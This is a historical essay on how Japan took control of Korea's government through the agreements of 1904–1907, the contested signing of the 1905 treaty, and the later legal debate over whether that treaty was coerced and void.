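# Japan's Protectorate over Korea (1905) and Its Annexation (1910)

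## Korea and Japan before the protectorate

Korea was a protectorate of Japan from November 1905 to August 1910. On 17 November 1905 the two governments signed a convention in Seoul, called the Eulsa Treaty in Korea, which gave Japan control of Korea's foreign relations. Japan later gained control of Korea's lawmaking, senior appointments, courts, prisons and police as well, and nearly all of the Korean army was disbanded. On 22 August 1910 the two governments signed another treaty, in which the emperor of Korea ceded the country to Japan. Japanese rule lasted until 1945.

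Sovereignty is the final authority to make a territory's laws, govern its people and deal with other states without anyone's permission. A protectorate is a state that keeps its ruler and government but has handed some of its powers, usually foreign relations, to another state. In an annexation, one state takes over another's territory and sovereignty, and the annexed state ceases to exist. The *American Journal of International Law* printed the 1905 treaty in 1907, next to the *Agreement between Japan and Corea, signed April 1, 1905, regarding Communications Services*. On paper, the protectorate could end, because the treaty gave Japan control only until Korea had "attained national strength", though it did not say who would judge that. The 1910 treaty, in UCLA's *Treaty of Annexation* (1910), made a "complete and permanent cession" of all rights of sovereignty.

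### The Korean state around 1900

Korea had long been a kingdom and a tributary of China, meaning its kings acknowledged the Chinese emperor as their superior. In October 1897 King Gojong (Kojong in many sources) took the title of emperor and renamed the country the Korean Empire, which put him on a level with the rulers of China and Japan. The constitution he proclaimed in August 1899 had the form of a constitutional monarchy but left absolute authority with the emperor and guaranteed his subjects no rights. He also took supreme command of the army through a board of marshals that he headed.

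Little limited the emperor's power. The Independence Club, a reform society, organised a mass assembly in Seoul in October 1898, and its members fought in the streets with a rival group, the Imperial Association. According to Nahm's (1999) *Register of the Japan, Koshikan (Korea) records*, a guide to the Japanese legation's files that includes a long chronology, an imperial decree dissolved both groups in November. The cabinet was also a weak check on the emperor. The prime minister was the highest official under him, but he drew his authority from the emperor and seldom kept it for long. Korea went through eight premierships between August 1894 and December 1897. None lasted a year, and one lasted three days. Foreign intervention caused much of this turnover, as cabinets friendly to Japan and to Russia displaced one another.

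Outside the capital, county magistrates collected taxes, ran the police and tried cases, serving under the governors of Korea's thirteen provinces. Reforms in 1894–95 had set up a national civil police on a European model under the Ministry of the Interior, but in the countryside the magistrates kept control. The new force was also small, with about 2,250 Korean policemen in 1904 for a population estimated in 1909 at almost thirteen million.

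Japanese officials later complained that local Korean officials used their courts and constables to extort property under the pretext of collecting unpaid taxes. The Japanese had a motive for saying this, since they wanted control of those powers, but the complaint probably had some basis. Officials who assessed taxes, arrested defaulters and then judged them could easily abuse their position, and Korean reformers had tried to separate some of these duties before Japan controlled the country.

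Under this structure, an outside power that could control or replace the emperor had no parliament to win over and no strong cabinet to get past. But in the counties, the official who handled taxes was also policeman and judge, so anyone who tried to reform one function soon had to consider what to do about the other two.

### China, Russia and Japan

The Korean peninsula lies between Japan and the Asian mainland and borders Russia and Manchuria, in north-eastern China. China regarded Korea as a dependent neighbour. Japan's leaders feared having a hostile great power so close to their islands, and they wanted Korea's trade and railways. As Russia moved into Manchuria, it looked for timber and harbours further south. An 1876 treaty with Japan opened Korea to Japanese residents and placed them under Japanese consuls, who soon had their own police. Between 1882 and 1886 Korea also made treaties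 with the United States, Britain, Germany, Italy, Russia and France, but all of these countries except Russia had less at stake in Korea than its three neighbours did.

In December 1884 a group of Korean progressives seized power with the help of the Japanese minister in Seoul (a diplomat one rank below an ambassador). Within days the Chinese officer Yuan Shikai put them down. China and Japan settled the dispute by a convention the next year, which held until 1894, when the Korean court asked for Chinese troops against the Donghak Rebellion, a peasant rising with a religious movement behind it. Japan sent a brigade of its own. In Nahm's chronology of the following weeks, the Korean government demanded that the Japanese troops leave, and four Western ministers urged both powers to withdraw together. On 26 June the Japanese minister pressed Gojong to carry out internal reforms, and the next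 day the foreign ministry in Tokyo instructed him to prepare a suitable pretext for war. In July Japanese troops occupied the palace and a reform cabinet took office. Koreans themselves wanted some of its reforms, but the reforms came with Japanese military pressure, ten years before the agreements that led to the protectorate.

Japan won the war with China, and in the peace treaty of April 1895 both countries recognised Korea's complete independence. But Japan gained less from the victory than it seemed. In October 1895 assassins killed Gojong's wife, Queen Min. Japan recalled its minister, Miura Gorō, who then stood trial for conspiracy. In February 1896 Gojong escaped to the Russian legation, where he lived for a year, and the pro-Japanese cabinet collapsed. In May 1896 Russia and Japan agreed on a memorandum, reprinted in the *Directory and Chronicle* (1904), about keeping troops in Korea.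 Japan could station four companies of up to 200 men each in Seoul, Busan and Wonsan to guard its settlements, and Russia could keep as many guards for its legation and consulates. Both forces were to leave once the danger had passed.

In 1897 Russia sent Korea military instructors and a financial adviser, a method Japan would later use with more success. The adviser displaced the Briton in charge of the customs. Japan protested, and in February 1898 demanded the financial post for itself. Britain also objected, and the Independence Club agitated against the Russians. In March the Korean government dismissed the adviser and asked the military instructors to leave, and Russia withdrew them. Korea had only a small army, but it stayed independent in these years because rivalry between foreign powers helped it resist any one of them.

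Even so, the Korean government had little freedom of action. In July 1901 it banned the export of grain to Japan. Japan protested, and the ban had ended by mid-November. In January 1903 the government forbade the circulation of notes issued by a Japanese bank. It repeated the order in early February and repealed it ten days later.

Meanwhile Japan and Russia negotiated over Korea without including the Koreans. In 1898 Japan proposed that Russia give it a free hand in Korea in return for a free hand in Manchuria. The Japanese statesman Itō Hirobumi took a similar plan to Russia in 1901, but the Russian foreign minister wanted to restrict the dispatch of Japanese troops, and the talks failed. An alliance with Britain in January 1902 strengthened Japan's bargaining position. At the end of 1903, with new negotiations going badly, the Japanese cabinet resolved that if they broke down it would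 bring Korea under its control, by force if necessary, while keeping up the appearance of an alliance. Korea declared itself neutral on 23 January 1904. Japanese troops entered Seoul on 9 February, the day before Japan declared war on Russia. The war ended in September 1905 with Russia accepting Japan's predominance in Korea, which left Gojong no neighbour to play off against Japan.

### The principal figures

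Gojong came to the throne as a boy in 1864 and reigned until July 1907, when he abdicated under pressure. His son Sunjong succeeded him and was the last emperor. Yi Wan-yong, foreign minister in the cabinet formed after Gojong fled to the Russian legation, later became prime minister and signed the agreement of July 1907 and the treaty of annexation.

On the Japanese side, Itō Hirobumi, a former prime minister, became the first Resident-General, Japan's chief representative in Seoul, in December 1905. His deputy, Sone Arasuke, succeeded him in June 1909. Terauchi Masatake, a general and minister of war, took over in May 1910 and carried out the annexation. Hayashi Gonsuke, Japan's minister in Seoul from 1899, signed the wartime agreements of 1904 and April 1905. Komura Jutarō had held the same post in the 1890s and was foreign minister during the war with Russia and in 1910. Katsura Tarō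 was prime minister in 1905 and 1910. The National Diet Library's *Japan's Annexation of Korea* names him as the probable author of the memorandum on which the annexation treaty was based. The *genrō*, a handful of elder statesmen who included Itō and the soldier Yamagata Aritomo, joined the cabinet in settling the largest questions of policy.

### The steps from 1904 to 1910

Control passed to Japan over six and a half years, partly by agreements and partly by measures that followed from them.

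| Date | Step | Function affected |
|---|---|---|
| 23 February 1904 | 1904 protocol | Administration: Korea to adopt Japanese advice. Defence: Japan may occupy strategic places |
| 22 August 1904 | Adviser agreement | Finance and diplomacy: Korea to consult advisers of Japan's choosing, and the Japanese government before making treaties |
| February 1905 | Appointment of a Japanese police adviser | Police: advice |
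| 1 April 1905 | Communications agreement | Post, telegraph and telephone: transfer to Japan |
| October 1905 | Japanese takeover of the customs service | Customs: transfer to Japan |
| 17 November 1905 | 1905 treaty | Foreign relations: transfer to Japan |
| 19–20 July 1907 | Gojong's abdication | The throne: passes to Sunjong |
| 24 July 1907 | 1907 agreement | Laws, important measures and senior appointments: the Resident-General's assent necessary |
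| 1 August 1907 | Disbandment of the army | Army: abolition, except for the palace guard |
| November 1907 | Entry of some 1,300 Japanese police advisers into the Korean police | Police: Japanese officers inside the force |
| 12 July 1909 | Memorandum on justice | Courts and prisons: transfer to Japan, from 1 November |
| 24 June 1910 | Memorandum on police | Police: transfer to Japan |
| 22 August 1910 | Annexation treaty, in force from 29 August | Sovereignty: cession to Japan |

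Japan's control over the Korean government increased between 1904 and 1909. In 1904 Korean officials still made the decisions on finance and diplomacy. The *Agreement between Japan and Korea, 1904* (1904), in "The World and Japan" Database, a collection of diplomatic texts at the University of Tokyo, required them to take an adviser's counsel on finance and important foreign business, and to consult the Japanese government before making treaties or granting concessions to foreigners, but it did not require them to obtain Japan's assent. The *Agreement between Japan and Korea, 1907* (1907), in the same database, barred them from passing any law without the Resident-General's prior assent. By the autumn of 1909 Japan was ready to run Korea's courts and prisons itself. Its chargé d'affaires in Washington announced that it would do so "for and in place of the Korean Government" in a letter that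 the U.S. Department of State published as *The Japanese Chargé to the Secretary of State* (1909).

Korea therefore stopped governing itself before it was annexed. JACAR's *Korea-Japan Agreement* (1907), a page from Japan's official archive of Asian historical records, dates the change to July 1907, after which the Korean government was only "a nominal existence". This is a fair description of lawmaking and appointments, but Japan had not yet taken over the courts and prisons, and armed resistance was about to spread.

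*Treaties Leading to Japan's Annexation of Korea* (2016), an article in *Korea Journal*, describes five of the agreements as a step-by-step seizure of sovereignty, which Japan carried out by military force and by threats against the emperor and his ministers. Its declared purpose is to help prove the annexation illegal. The sequence is not in dispute, and Japanese troops were certainly present, but the sequence alone cannot show that anyone in Tokyo planned it in advance, because Japan's aims may have grown after each stage.

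The 1905 treaty transferred only one function of government to Japan, the conduct of foreign relations. It gave Japan no command of the Korean army and no authority over the courts, and it left the emperor on his throne with his own cabinet. But by November 1905 Japan already controlled the posts, telegraphs and customs, had advisers in the finance ministry and the police, and kept an army in the country. The treaty also left earlier agreements in force wherever they did not conflict with it. Did Japan gain the remaining functions through the powers the treaty conferred, Korea's earlier promises to take Japanese advice, the presence of troops, or new agreements with a government that was less able to refuse each time?

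## Binding advice under the wartime agreements of 1904 and 1905

In February 1904, almost twenty-one months before Korea gave up control of its foreign relations, its government promised in writing to follow Japanese advice. A government can ordinarily ignore a foreign adviser or dismiss him, as Korea dismissed its Russian financial adviser in 1898. Advice becomes binding when the government has promised to follow it, or when the adviser can make the consequences of refusal so severe that a promise hardly matters. From that month, Japan had both the promise and an army in the capital.

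In January 1904, with war between Japan and Russia close, Gojong tried to keep Korea out of it. Kim's *Emperor Gwangmu's Diplomatic Struggles to Protect His Sovereignty before and after 1905*, which defends Gojong and uses his reign name, describes how he sent an emissary to Chefoo in China. The French consul there, who was also Korea's honorary consul, passed a declaration of neutrality to the Western powers. Britain, Germany, France and Italy sent friendly replies before the end of the month, but none sent forces to uphold Korea's neutrality. Japan ignored the declaration, and its army entered Korea before the first agreement was signed.

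The Russian minister left under Japanese escort on 12 February, three days after Japanese troops entered Seoul. Japan maintained that Korea had permitted the landings, while Russia replied that permission extorted from a neutral state had no force. The acting foreign minister signed the 1904 protocol with Hayashi on 23 February. Whatever Korean ministers had agreed to beforehand, by then Japanese troops were in the city and the ministers had no Russian legation to turn to.

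### The 1904 protocol

The *Protocol between Japan and Korea, 1904* (1904), in "The World and Japan" Database, has six short articles. Under Article I, Korea was to place "full confidence" in the Japanese government and "adopt the advice of the latter in regard to improvements in administration". The word "adopt" required Korea to follow the advice, whereas a promise to consider it would have left Korea free to decline. The article covered only improvements in administration, but it did not define an improvement, and most of what a government does is administration. It also did not name an arbiter for disputes or set an end date for the duty.

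In Article II Japan undertook to ensure the "safety and repose" of the imperial house, and in Article III it "definitively" guaranteed Korea's independence and territorial integrity. On its face, Article III committed Japan not to annex Korea. The guarantee is hard to reconcile with Article I, since a state that must adopt another's advice on its own administration is not fully independent. Japan's supporters argued that misgovernment had made Korea vulnerable to China and then Russia, so Korea needed reform to be independent, and Japan would have to supply the reform because Korea would not. This argument was flawed because Korean resistance to the advice became further evidence that Korea needed it.

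Under Article IV, if a third power's aggression or "internal disturbances" endangered the imperial house or Korea's territory, Japan was to take the necessary measures immediately and Korea was to give it "full facilities". Japan could also occupy places of strategic value when circumstances required. The article did not say who would judge the circumstances, so in practice the decision fell to Japan, which had the troops. Japan could easily treat a rising against its advice as an internal disturbance. JACAR's *Korea-Japan Protocol* summarises the agreement as removing the limits on Japanese military movements in Korea. Eight years earlier, Japan had accepted a limit of four companies to guard its settlements.

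Article V barred both governments from making arrangements with a third power contrary to the protocol's principles, unless the other consented. Only Korea, however, was looking for protection against the other signatory. Article VI left the details to Japan's representative and the Korean foreign minister. Hayashi obtained two more agreements in the next fourteen months. Neither cites Article VI, but each carries only his seal and that of the minister then in charge of Korean foreign affairs.

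### The two advisers

In a protocol of April 1898, reprinted in *Directory and Chronicle 1904*, Russia and Japan each promised not to appoint financial advisers or military instructors in Korea without first reaching agreement with the other. Japan therefore needed Russia's agreement to place a Japanese adviser at the Korean treasury until the two countries went to war.

Under the adviser agreement of 22 August 1904, Korea was to engage a Japanese financial adviser and a foreign diplomatic adviser, both recommended by the Japanese government. The text in "The World and Japan" Database required Korea to take the financial adviser's counsel on "all matters concerning finance", but the diplomatic adviser's only on important diplomatic matters. On this wording, an adviser could delay a decision by withholding his counsel but could not dictate it. However, Korea had already promised in the protocol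 to adopt the Japanese government's advice on administration, so it was largely bound to follow an adviser's counsel if that government supported it. The agreement had no clause allowing Korea to dismiss either adviser.

The third article, on consulting Japan about treaties and concessions, could have alarmed other governments, whose citizens held Korean mines and railways, and Komura quickly tried to reassure them. *Mr. Griscom to Mr. Hay*, a report by the American minister in Tokyo, relayed Komura's assurance that the article would not affect existing treaties or concessions, or interfere with legitimate foreign enterprises in future. Griscom also noted that the new financial adviser, Megata Tanetarō, was a Harvard graduate and that the diplomatic adviser, Durham White Stevens, was an American.

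Stevens was a foreigner, as the agreement required, but hardly neutral, since he came to the post from Japan's legation in Washington, where he was counsellor. In October 1904, according to a *New York Times* report reproduced in sakuramochi-jp's *Durham White Stevens* (2015), the emperor of Japan awarded him the Grand Cross of the Sacred Treasure, his fourth decoration. Korea's foreign ministry had to consult him on its most important business, including its dealings with Japan.

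### Megata's currency reform

Megata took up his post in October 1904, and his currency reform is the clearest case of an adviser making the decisions. Korea did need a reform. Its currency was nominally on a silver standard, but people used nickel coins and copper "cash", which were worth so little that a traveller might need several mules to carry his money. The government had issued too many nickels and had licensed private individuals to strike more, and counterfeiters in Japan, China and Korea added their own. Customs officers at the port of Chemulpo, now Incheon, confiscated more than 3.5 million false coins and blanks. At the lowest point, 250 won in nickels bought 100 yen. Homer Hulbert, an American teacher in Seoul who later attacked Megata's policy, had written in 1903 that Korea had to make its currency sounder.

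Megata moved Korea to a gold standard, banned private minting and, from July 1905, exchanged the old nickels for new coins. Officials sorted the nickels into three classes. They gave one new won for every two old won in the best class and one for every five in the second. They defaced the rest, which were counterfeit or debased, and returned them to their owners without compensation. A new won was worth one yen, so a trader with 1,000 old won received the equivalent of 500 yen if his coins were in the best class and 200 yen if they were in the second. At the worst market rate, 1,000 won in nickels had fetched 400 yen.

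By 15 October the reform had taken in about 10.7 million won, 1.4 million of it through tax payments. Megata had estimated that there were 17 million won in official nickels and 4 million in full-weight counterfeits, so he had withdrawn roughly half the total in three and a half months. The exchange rate settled at 200 won to 100 yen, as he had set for good coins.

The speed of the withdrawal left merchants in Seoul short of money. Gojong offered to advance them 300,000 yen, which Megata's defenders dismissed as a ploy to win gratitude for the emperor and embarrass the adviser. Megata instead arranged loans on easy terms in cases he considered deserving. He also overruled the imperial treasurer, who insisted on one million yen for the crown princess's funeral. Megata went through the estimate, objected to prices above the market rate and cut the sum to half a million.

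The new system depended on a Japanese bank, the Dai-Ichi Bank, whose notes Korea had tried to ban in 1903. The bank became the Korean government's central treasury, and the government made its notes compulsory currency. Korea borrowed 6.5 million yen in three loans in 1905, at 6 or 7 per cent, and put about two-thirds into the reform. Critics claimed that Korean capitalists would have lent the money more cheaply. Megata's side denied that the capitalists had made any genuine offer, and claimed that the only such scheme had relied on borrowing abroad. In 1906 Korea borrowed a further 10 million yen from the Industrial Bank of Japan, with its customs revenue as security, but received only 90 yen for every 100 it owed.

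Schiltz (2007), in *As Close as Lips and Teeth*, argues that the reform turned Korea into a subsidiary of the Japanese economy and answered a strategic need rather than a conventional economic problem. That may understate how bad the nickel coins were, and a stable exchange rate was useful to Koreans too. But his argument is persuasive on the choice of remedy, because a sound currency did not require Japanese loans or a Japanese bank's notes. Korean ministers still issued the laws and signed the contracts, but it is difficult to find a point at which they chose between Megata's plan and another.

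### Post, telegraph and telephone

The communications agreement of 1 April 1905 dropped the language of advice. In the text the *American Journal of International Law* reprinted under *Official Documents*, Korea transferred its postal, telegraph and telephone services to Japan outright, with their land, buildings and equipment, except for the imperial household's telephones. To extend the network, Japan could take state land without payment and private land with compensation, and could import materials duty-free. Korea could keep its Board of Communication as long as it did not interfere.

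In return, Japan agreed to pay for extending the services, employ as many Koreans as possible, and give Korea a "suitable percentage" of any adequate profit. It might return the services once the Korean government had "an ample surplus" in its finances, but only after the two governments had consulted. Japan could therefore refuse to return them, and the surplus would depend on budgets and loans that Megata supervised.

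The agreement also gave Japan control of part of Korea's foreign relations seven months before the 1905 treaty. Japan would now act in place of Korea's diplomats on postal and telegraph matters, rather than advise them. Under Article VII, it was to exercise Korea's rights and perform its duties under existing arrangements with foreign powers, and to conclude any new ones on Korea's behalf.

For Gojong the practical effect was at least as serious. A telegram to a Korean legation in Europe, or a letter to a foreign head of state, now had to be sent from a Japanese office unless he found another way to send it. He had begun looking for other ways before the transfer, and in March 1905, as Kim relates, he secretly sent a letter to the tsar through Russia's former minister to Korea, who was then in Shanghai. By the autumn, the Japanese were watching the foreign legations in Seoul, and Gojong was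 relying on a foreign courier, Hulbert, who sent an imperial letter to the United States in the American legation's diplomatic pouch. Korea could still communicate abroad, but only slowly and with help from foreigners who might tell their own governments what it was doing, as the American minister did.

### Military rule during the war

Japan's garrison army, formed in March 1904, imposed military regulations itself instead of advising Korean ministers to adopt them. In July its commander posted the regulations along the main railways and telegraph lines, and in November he extended them to the whole country, without consulting the Korean government or obtaining its agreement. They made each town and village responsible for the lines that crossed its land. Anyone who damaged the lines or sheltered an offender could be executed, and the army paid informers.

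Between July 1904 and October 1905, courts martial run by the Kempeitai, the Japanese military police, sentenced 257 Koreans, 35 of whom were executed. The Korean government protested that the trials were unfair and the penalties too harsh, and demanded that its own officials attend. Japan replied that Korea could not claim attendance as a right. Defenders of the army later said instead that it had offered to admit a Korean official to each trial, and that the Korean government had refused because it wanted its own courts to hear the cases. Under either account, the army alone decided whether to impose death sentences on Koreans for offences committed in Korea.

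The Japanese army took over policing in Seoul in July 1904, and its military police, the Kempeitai, searched for weapons and controlled newspapers and meetings. In January 1905 the army forbade Korean officials, soldiers and police from "recklessly engaging in the police duties of preserving public peace and order". It had set up a military government in October 1904 in the north-eastern province of Hamgyong, where Japanese and Russian troops had fought, and claimed the right to appoint and dismiss governors and magistrates there. Candidates for local office had to understand Japanese. The Korean government objected and tried to frustrate the army by transferring magistrates to other posts.

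Article IV of the 1904 protocol allowed Japan to take "necessary measures" and occupy strategic places. This could justify guarding the army's railways in wartime, but it did not give Japan jurisdiction over Koreans or control of the Korean press. In May 1905 the garrison army's chief of staff, Ōtani Kikuzō, explained the appeal of martial law. Japan's consular police could deal only with Japanese residents, he wrote, whereas under martial law the Kempeitai could regulate everything to do with public order, whoever was involved.

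### Japan's control before the 1905 treaty

According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, the protocol of February 1904 in effect made Korea a protectorate. This understates Japan's control of Hamgyong under military government, but it fairly describes the treasury after Megata's arrival. It is less accurate for foreign relations. Korea still had legations abroad, and in March 1905 its acting minister in London asked Britain to confirm Korean independence, a request Japan would not have advised. Foreign ministers in Seoul still dealt with Gojong's government, and the adviser agreement did not bind other states.

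Japan was also weak in the countryside. Megata sent financial officials to the provincial governors only in the summer of 1905, and he had not yet started on the tax system, which gave county magistrates much of their power. Money was short, so Japan could send few advisers of any kind. Even the Japanese police adviser hired in February 1905 owed his post partly to Korean ministers, who hoped a stronger Korean police force would push back the Kempeitai. Binding advice worked well at the treasury and the telegraph office, where a few officials could control business for the whole country. To control tax collection or policing in the same way, Japan would have needed its own people in every county.

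Peace with Russia in September 1905 weakened the case for martial law, although the Japanese cabinet had decided on 31 May 1904 to keep troops in Korea after the war. Gojong still had the right to appeal to other governments. Stevens could advise against an appeal and Japanese clerks could stop a telegram, but as long as foreign states recognised Korea's own diplomats, a letter that reached those states still came from an independent government.

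## Consent and coercion in the 1905 treaty

Japan needed Korea's consent to take over Korean diplomacy by treaty, and it had told Russia that it would obtain that consent. In the peace talks of 1905, Russia wanted to forbid any Japanese measure that infringed the Korean emperor's sovereignty. Komura, Japan's negotiator, refused, arguing that Korea was no longer fully independent. The two sides settled on a declaration in the minutes that Japan would take such measures in agreement with the Korean government. Sakamoto Shigeki's *日韓保護条約の効力* (1995) describes the exchange in a legal study of the 1905 treaty that draws mainly on Japanese official documents.

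On 27 October the Japanese cabinet authorised Hayashi to conclude the treaty and chose early November as the time. It wanted the troops then travelling to Seoul to arrive, as far as possible, before he began. If Korea seemed certain to refuse, Japan would go ahead without a signed treaty, notify Korea that a protectorate now existed, and explain to the other powers why this had been unavoidable. The cabinet also sent Itō, then president of the Privy Council, to Seoul as a special envoy, officially to make a sympathy visit to the imperial house.

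### The talks of 15 to 17 November

Itō reached Seoul on 9 November and delivered a letter from the Japanese emperor the next day. Gojong pleaded illness and put off a further meeting until 15 November, when the two men talked for four hours. According to the Japanese record of this audience, Gojong complained at length about Japan's conduct until Itō lost patience and produced the draft treaty. Itō told him that the draft was final. He said that Gojong was free to refuse, but that Japan had made up its mind and refusing the treaty would leave Korea worse off than accepting it.

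Gojong answered that he could not decide so serious a matter alone and had to consult his ministers and find out what the people thought. Itō asked whether Gojong, as the ruler of a monarchy, meant to incite the people by talking of their wishes. Gojong then agreed that Hayashi would submit the draft to the foreign minister, and that the cabinet would form a view and ask for the emperor's approval. Itō pressed him to order the foreign minister that night to reach agreement and sign, and Gojong promised to act quickly. Even in the Japanese version, Gojong had agreed to negotiations and had reserved the final decision for himself.

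At about three the next afternoon, thirty-four hours before the treaty was signed, Hayashi handed the draft to Pak Che-sun, the foreign minister. Itō meanwhile received the other principal ministers at his lodgings. Han Kyu-sŏl, the prime minister, conceded that Korea owed its independence to Japanese support, but asked to keep that independence at least in name. Itō replied that the treaty would free Korea to build up its strength at home, and that he wanted a plain yes or no. The meeting ended at half past seven without an answer.

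Pak told Hayashi that he could hardly refuse, but that acceptance would ruin the country and might get him assassinated. Hayashi concluded that the ministers all knew they had to give way and wanted the emperor to take responsibility. He told Tokyo that, if necessary, he would go with them to the palace and have the matter decided there.

On 17 November, the ministers met Hayashi at the Japanese legation at eleven in the morning and insisted on a last discussion with Gojong. According to the Japanese foreign ministry's history of Komura's diplomacy, the palace conference that followed rejected the treaty. Hayashi sent for Itō, who arrived at eight in the evening with Hasegawa Yoshimichi, the commander of the garrison army, and an escort of mounted Kempeitai. Gojong declined to see Itō, again because of illness, and asked him to reach a friendly settlement with the ministers. This gave Itō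 an excuse to join the Korean cabinet's deliberations, and he soon took them over, asking each minister for his opinion.

| Minister | Office | Answer in the Japanese record |
|---|---|---|
| Han Kyu-sŏl | Prime minister | Refused |
| Min Yŏng-gi | Finance | Refused |
| Pak Che-sun | Foreign affairs | Disagreed, but would have no choice if commanded |
| Yi Wan-yong | Education | Agreed |
| Yi Ha-yŏng | Justice | Agreed |
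| Yi Kŭn-t'aek | Army | Agreed |
| Yi Chi-yong | Interior | Agreed |
| Kwŏn Chung-hyŏn | Agriculture, commerce and industry | Agreed |

Itō did not count Pak as an opponent, which left only two ministers opposed. He told Han that a majority normally decided a vote, so Han, as prime minister, should now obtain the Korean emperor's sanction and have the treaty signed. He asked whether Han meant to refuse and break off relations with Japan, and added that he had come on the Japanese emperor's orders and would not let the ministers make a fool of him. Han replied that he had gone against his sovereign's wishes and differed from his colleagues, so he could only resign and await punishment. He withdrew to another room in tears.

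Japan's envoy, Itō, polled Korea's cabinet, chose the rule for counting the votes and announced the result. Korea's constitution gave the emperor the power to make treaties, so a majority of ministers could only advise him. Koreans later condemned five ministers as the "five traitors". The usual list leaves out Yi Ha-yŏng and includes Pak, who had told Itō that he disagreed but then signed.

### What Itō changed and what he refused

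With Han out of the room, Itō accepted several changes to the draft he had called final. Kwŏn asked for a guarantee for the imperial family, and Itō added an article in which Japan undertook to maintain the family's "welfare and dignity". He also removed words from Article I that described Japan as conducting Korea's foreign relations entirely by itself. Yi Wan-yong wanted a promise that Japan would not interfere in internal administration. Itō did not give one, but added a phrase to Article III about the Resident-General's duties. In the English text of the *Convention between Japan and Korea, 1905* (1905), from "The World and Japan" Database, the Resident-General resides in Seoul "primarily" to direct diplomatic affairs. The Japanese word, *moppara*, can mean either "solely" or "chiefly", so Yi could have believed he had obtained more than the English version gave him.

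The ministers also asked for an expiry date, and Itō refused. Yi Chi-yong then took the draft to Gojong and returned with a request for a clause that would cancel the treaty once Korea was rich and strong enough to maintain its independence. Itō added to the preamble by hand that the treaty would last until Korea's strength was recognised. This wording added a condition Gojong had not requested, that somebody acknowledge Korea's strength before the treaty could end.

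In the Japanese record, Gojong said he was especially satisfied with this. If he did, that statement and Han's remark about opposing his sovereign's wishes are the best evidence that he consented. But Yi Chi-yong relayed the emperor's words from his rooms, Japanese officials wrote them down, and Gojong soon denied abroad that he had agreed. Japan's minister in Washington, Takahira Kogorō, told American officials he could not rule out that Japan's measures differed from the emperor's wishes.

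Hayashi reported on 18 November that the Korean ministers understood that signing was unavoidable, but that none would come forward and accept it. But Japan's declaration to Washington five days later, printed with the Office of the Historian's *Agreement between the governments of Japan and Korea* (1905), described Korea's government as "in accord" with Japan about "the absolute necessity of the measure".

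### Conflicting accounts of the night

The treaty carries the seals of Hayashi and Pak, who signed at about one in the morning on 18 November. According to the Japanese record, Pak telephoned his ministry for his official seal. Hayashi later said that the official who kept it had been out and brought it to the palace two hours late. The *China Gazette*, a Shanghai newspaper, reported instead that Kempeitai went to the foreign minister's residence, where a Japanese diplomat named Numano seized the seal, and that the Japanese then stamped the treaty themselves. According to the Korean chronicle *Taehan kyenyŏnsa*, by Chŏng Kyo, Numano and an interpreter went to the ministry and claimed to have an imperial order, and Stevens, the diplomatic adviser, handed over the seal while Japanese soldiers surrounded the building.

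The Korean and Shanghai versions differ on where the Japanese found the seal and who released it, but both name Numano, whom the Japanese documents do not mention. Either version, if true, would undermine the claim that Pak sealed the treaty by choice.

Accounts of Prime Minister Han's departure also conflict. Totsuka (2011), in *Japan's Colonization of Korea in Light of International Law*, quotes the historian Carter Eckert, who wrote that Japanese gendarmes dragged Han from the chamber. Colonel Nishiyotsutsuji, an officer in Itō's party, gave a still more damaging account in his 1930 recollections. He wrote that as Han left, Itō said in a loud whisper that they should kill him if he made too much fuss. When somebody later asked where Han was, Itō murmured that they had probably done it. Two or three ministers who understood Japanese passed this along, and the signing then went quickly.

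The colonel had no obvious reason to discredit Itō, but he was writing about 25 years later. His story is also hard to reconcile with an account by the Japanese writer Matsumiya, in which Itō left the palace before the sealing. Sakamoto knew the recollections only from quotations by other historians.

Nobody disputes that Japanese troops were in Seoul. Chŏng described cavalry, artillery and between 20,000 and 30,000 infantry entering the city on the morning of 17 November, so that residents could not move freely. Hasegawa's forces had held repeated exercises in the preceding days. *(528) Eulsa Treaty*, a newspaper column by Lankov, a historian of Korea, describes guns trained on the palace. The historian Nakatsuka Akira adds that the Kempeitai and the Japanese advisers' police were watching every minister. The Japanese foreign ministry's own history of Komura's diplomacy calls the methods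 high-handed and conspiratorial.

### Coercion of the state and of its representatives

According to lawyers at the time, this pressure would make the treaty void only if someone had threatened the negotiator himself. A treaty that a strong state extracted from a weak one by threatening war remained valid. The Japanese jurist Senga Tsurutarō wrote in 1909 that a signature obtained by saying "sign or I will kill you" had no effect, but one obtained by saying "sign or we will go to war" was valid. Lassa Oppenheim drew the same distinction in his English textbook, first published in 1905.

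Jurists upheld treaties made under threat of war for a practical reason. A defeated state usually signs a peace treaty because it has little choice, and if it could repudiate the treaty on that ground, a victor would have no safe way to end a war short of conquest. The general rule favoured stronger states, though a few writers wanted to limit it. The eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel thought that a state could plead coercion against unjustly oppressive peace terms.

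Francis Rey, a lecturer at the Paris law faculty, argued in 1906 that the Korean treaty was void because Japan had coerced Korea's representatives in person. He relied on dispatches from East Asia reporting that Gojong and his ministers had held out for two days and then yielded to the soldiers who escorted Itō and Hayashi. Rey called this "moral and physical violence". He also argued that Japan had recognised Korean independence in at least four treaties since 1894 and so could not lawfully accept a protectorate over it.

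Sakamoto finds Rey's point about the earlier promises weak because two states can ordinarily replace an old treaty with a new one, and Article IV of the 1905 treaty preserved earlier agreements only where they were consistent with it. This seems right, but it assumes that Korea freely consented to the replacement, since otherwise the old guarantees still stood.

The Japanese jurist Ariga Nagao responded only to Rey's argument about coercion. He did not deny that Itō had gone to the palace with many gendarmes and policemen and joined the ministers' meeting. The two men agreed on much of what happened and disagreed mainly about how to classify it.

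In 1963 the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts rules of international law, considered the question while preparing a law of treaties. Totsuka built his case around its report, published in the Commission's yearbook (International Law Commission, 1964). In the passage he quotes, the Commission found general agreement that a state could treat a treaty as null if it resulted from threats "applied to individuals with respect to their own persons or in their personal capacity". It named the 1905 treaty as one of four historical examples.

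Totsuka, a Japanese human rights lawyer, came across the 1963 report in a London library in 1992. He based an argument on it, which the International Fellowship of Reconciliation, a non-governmental organisation, submitted to the UN Commission on Human Rights in February 1993. When an opposition member raised the matter in the Diet, Japan's parliament, the foreign ministry replied that the International Law Commission's 1966 report had not discussed the treaty's validity. Totsuka objects that the ministry did not mention that the UN General Assembly had adopted the 1963 report.

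The Commission's opinion carries weight because its members had no stake in the Korean dispute. But it cited Korea as an example of a rule without ruling on the facts, and the General Assembly's approval did not make that example a legal judgment. Totsuka's case therefore still depends on what happened in the palace.

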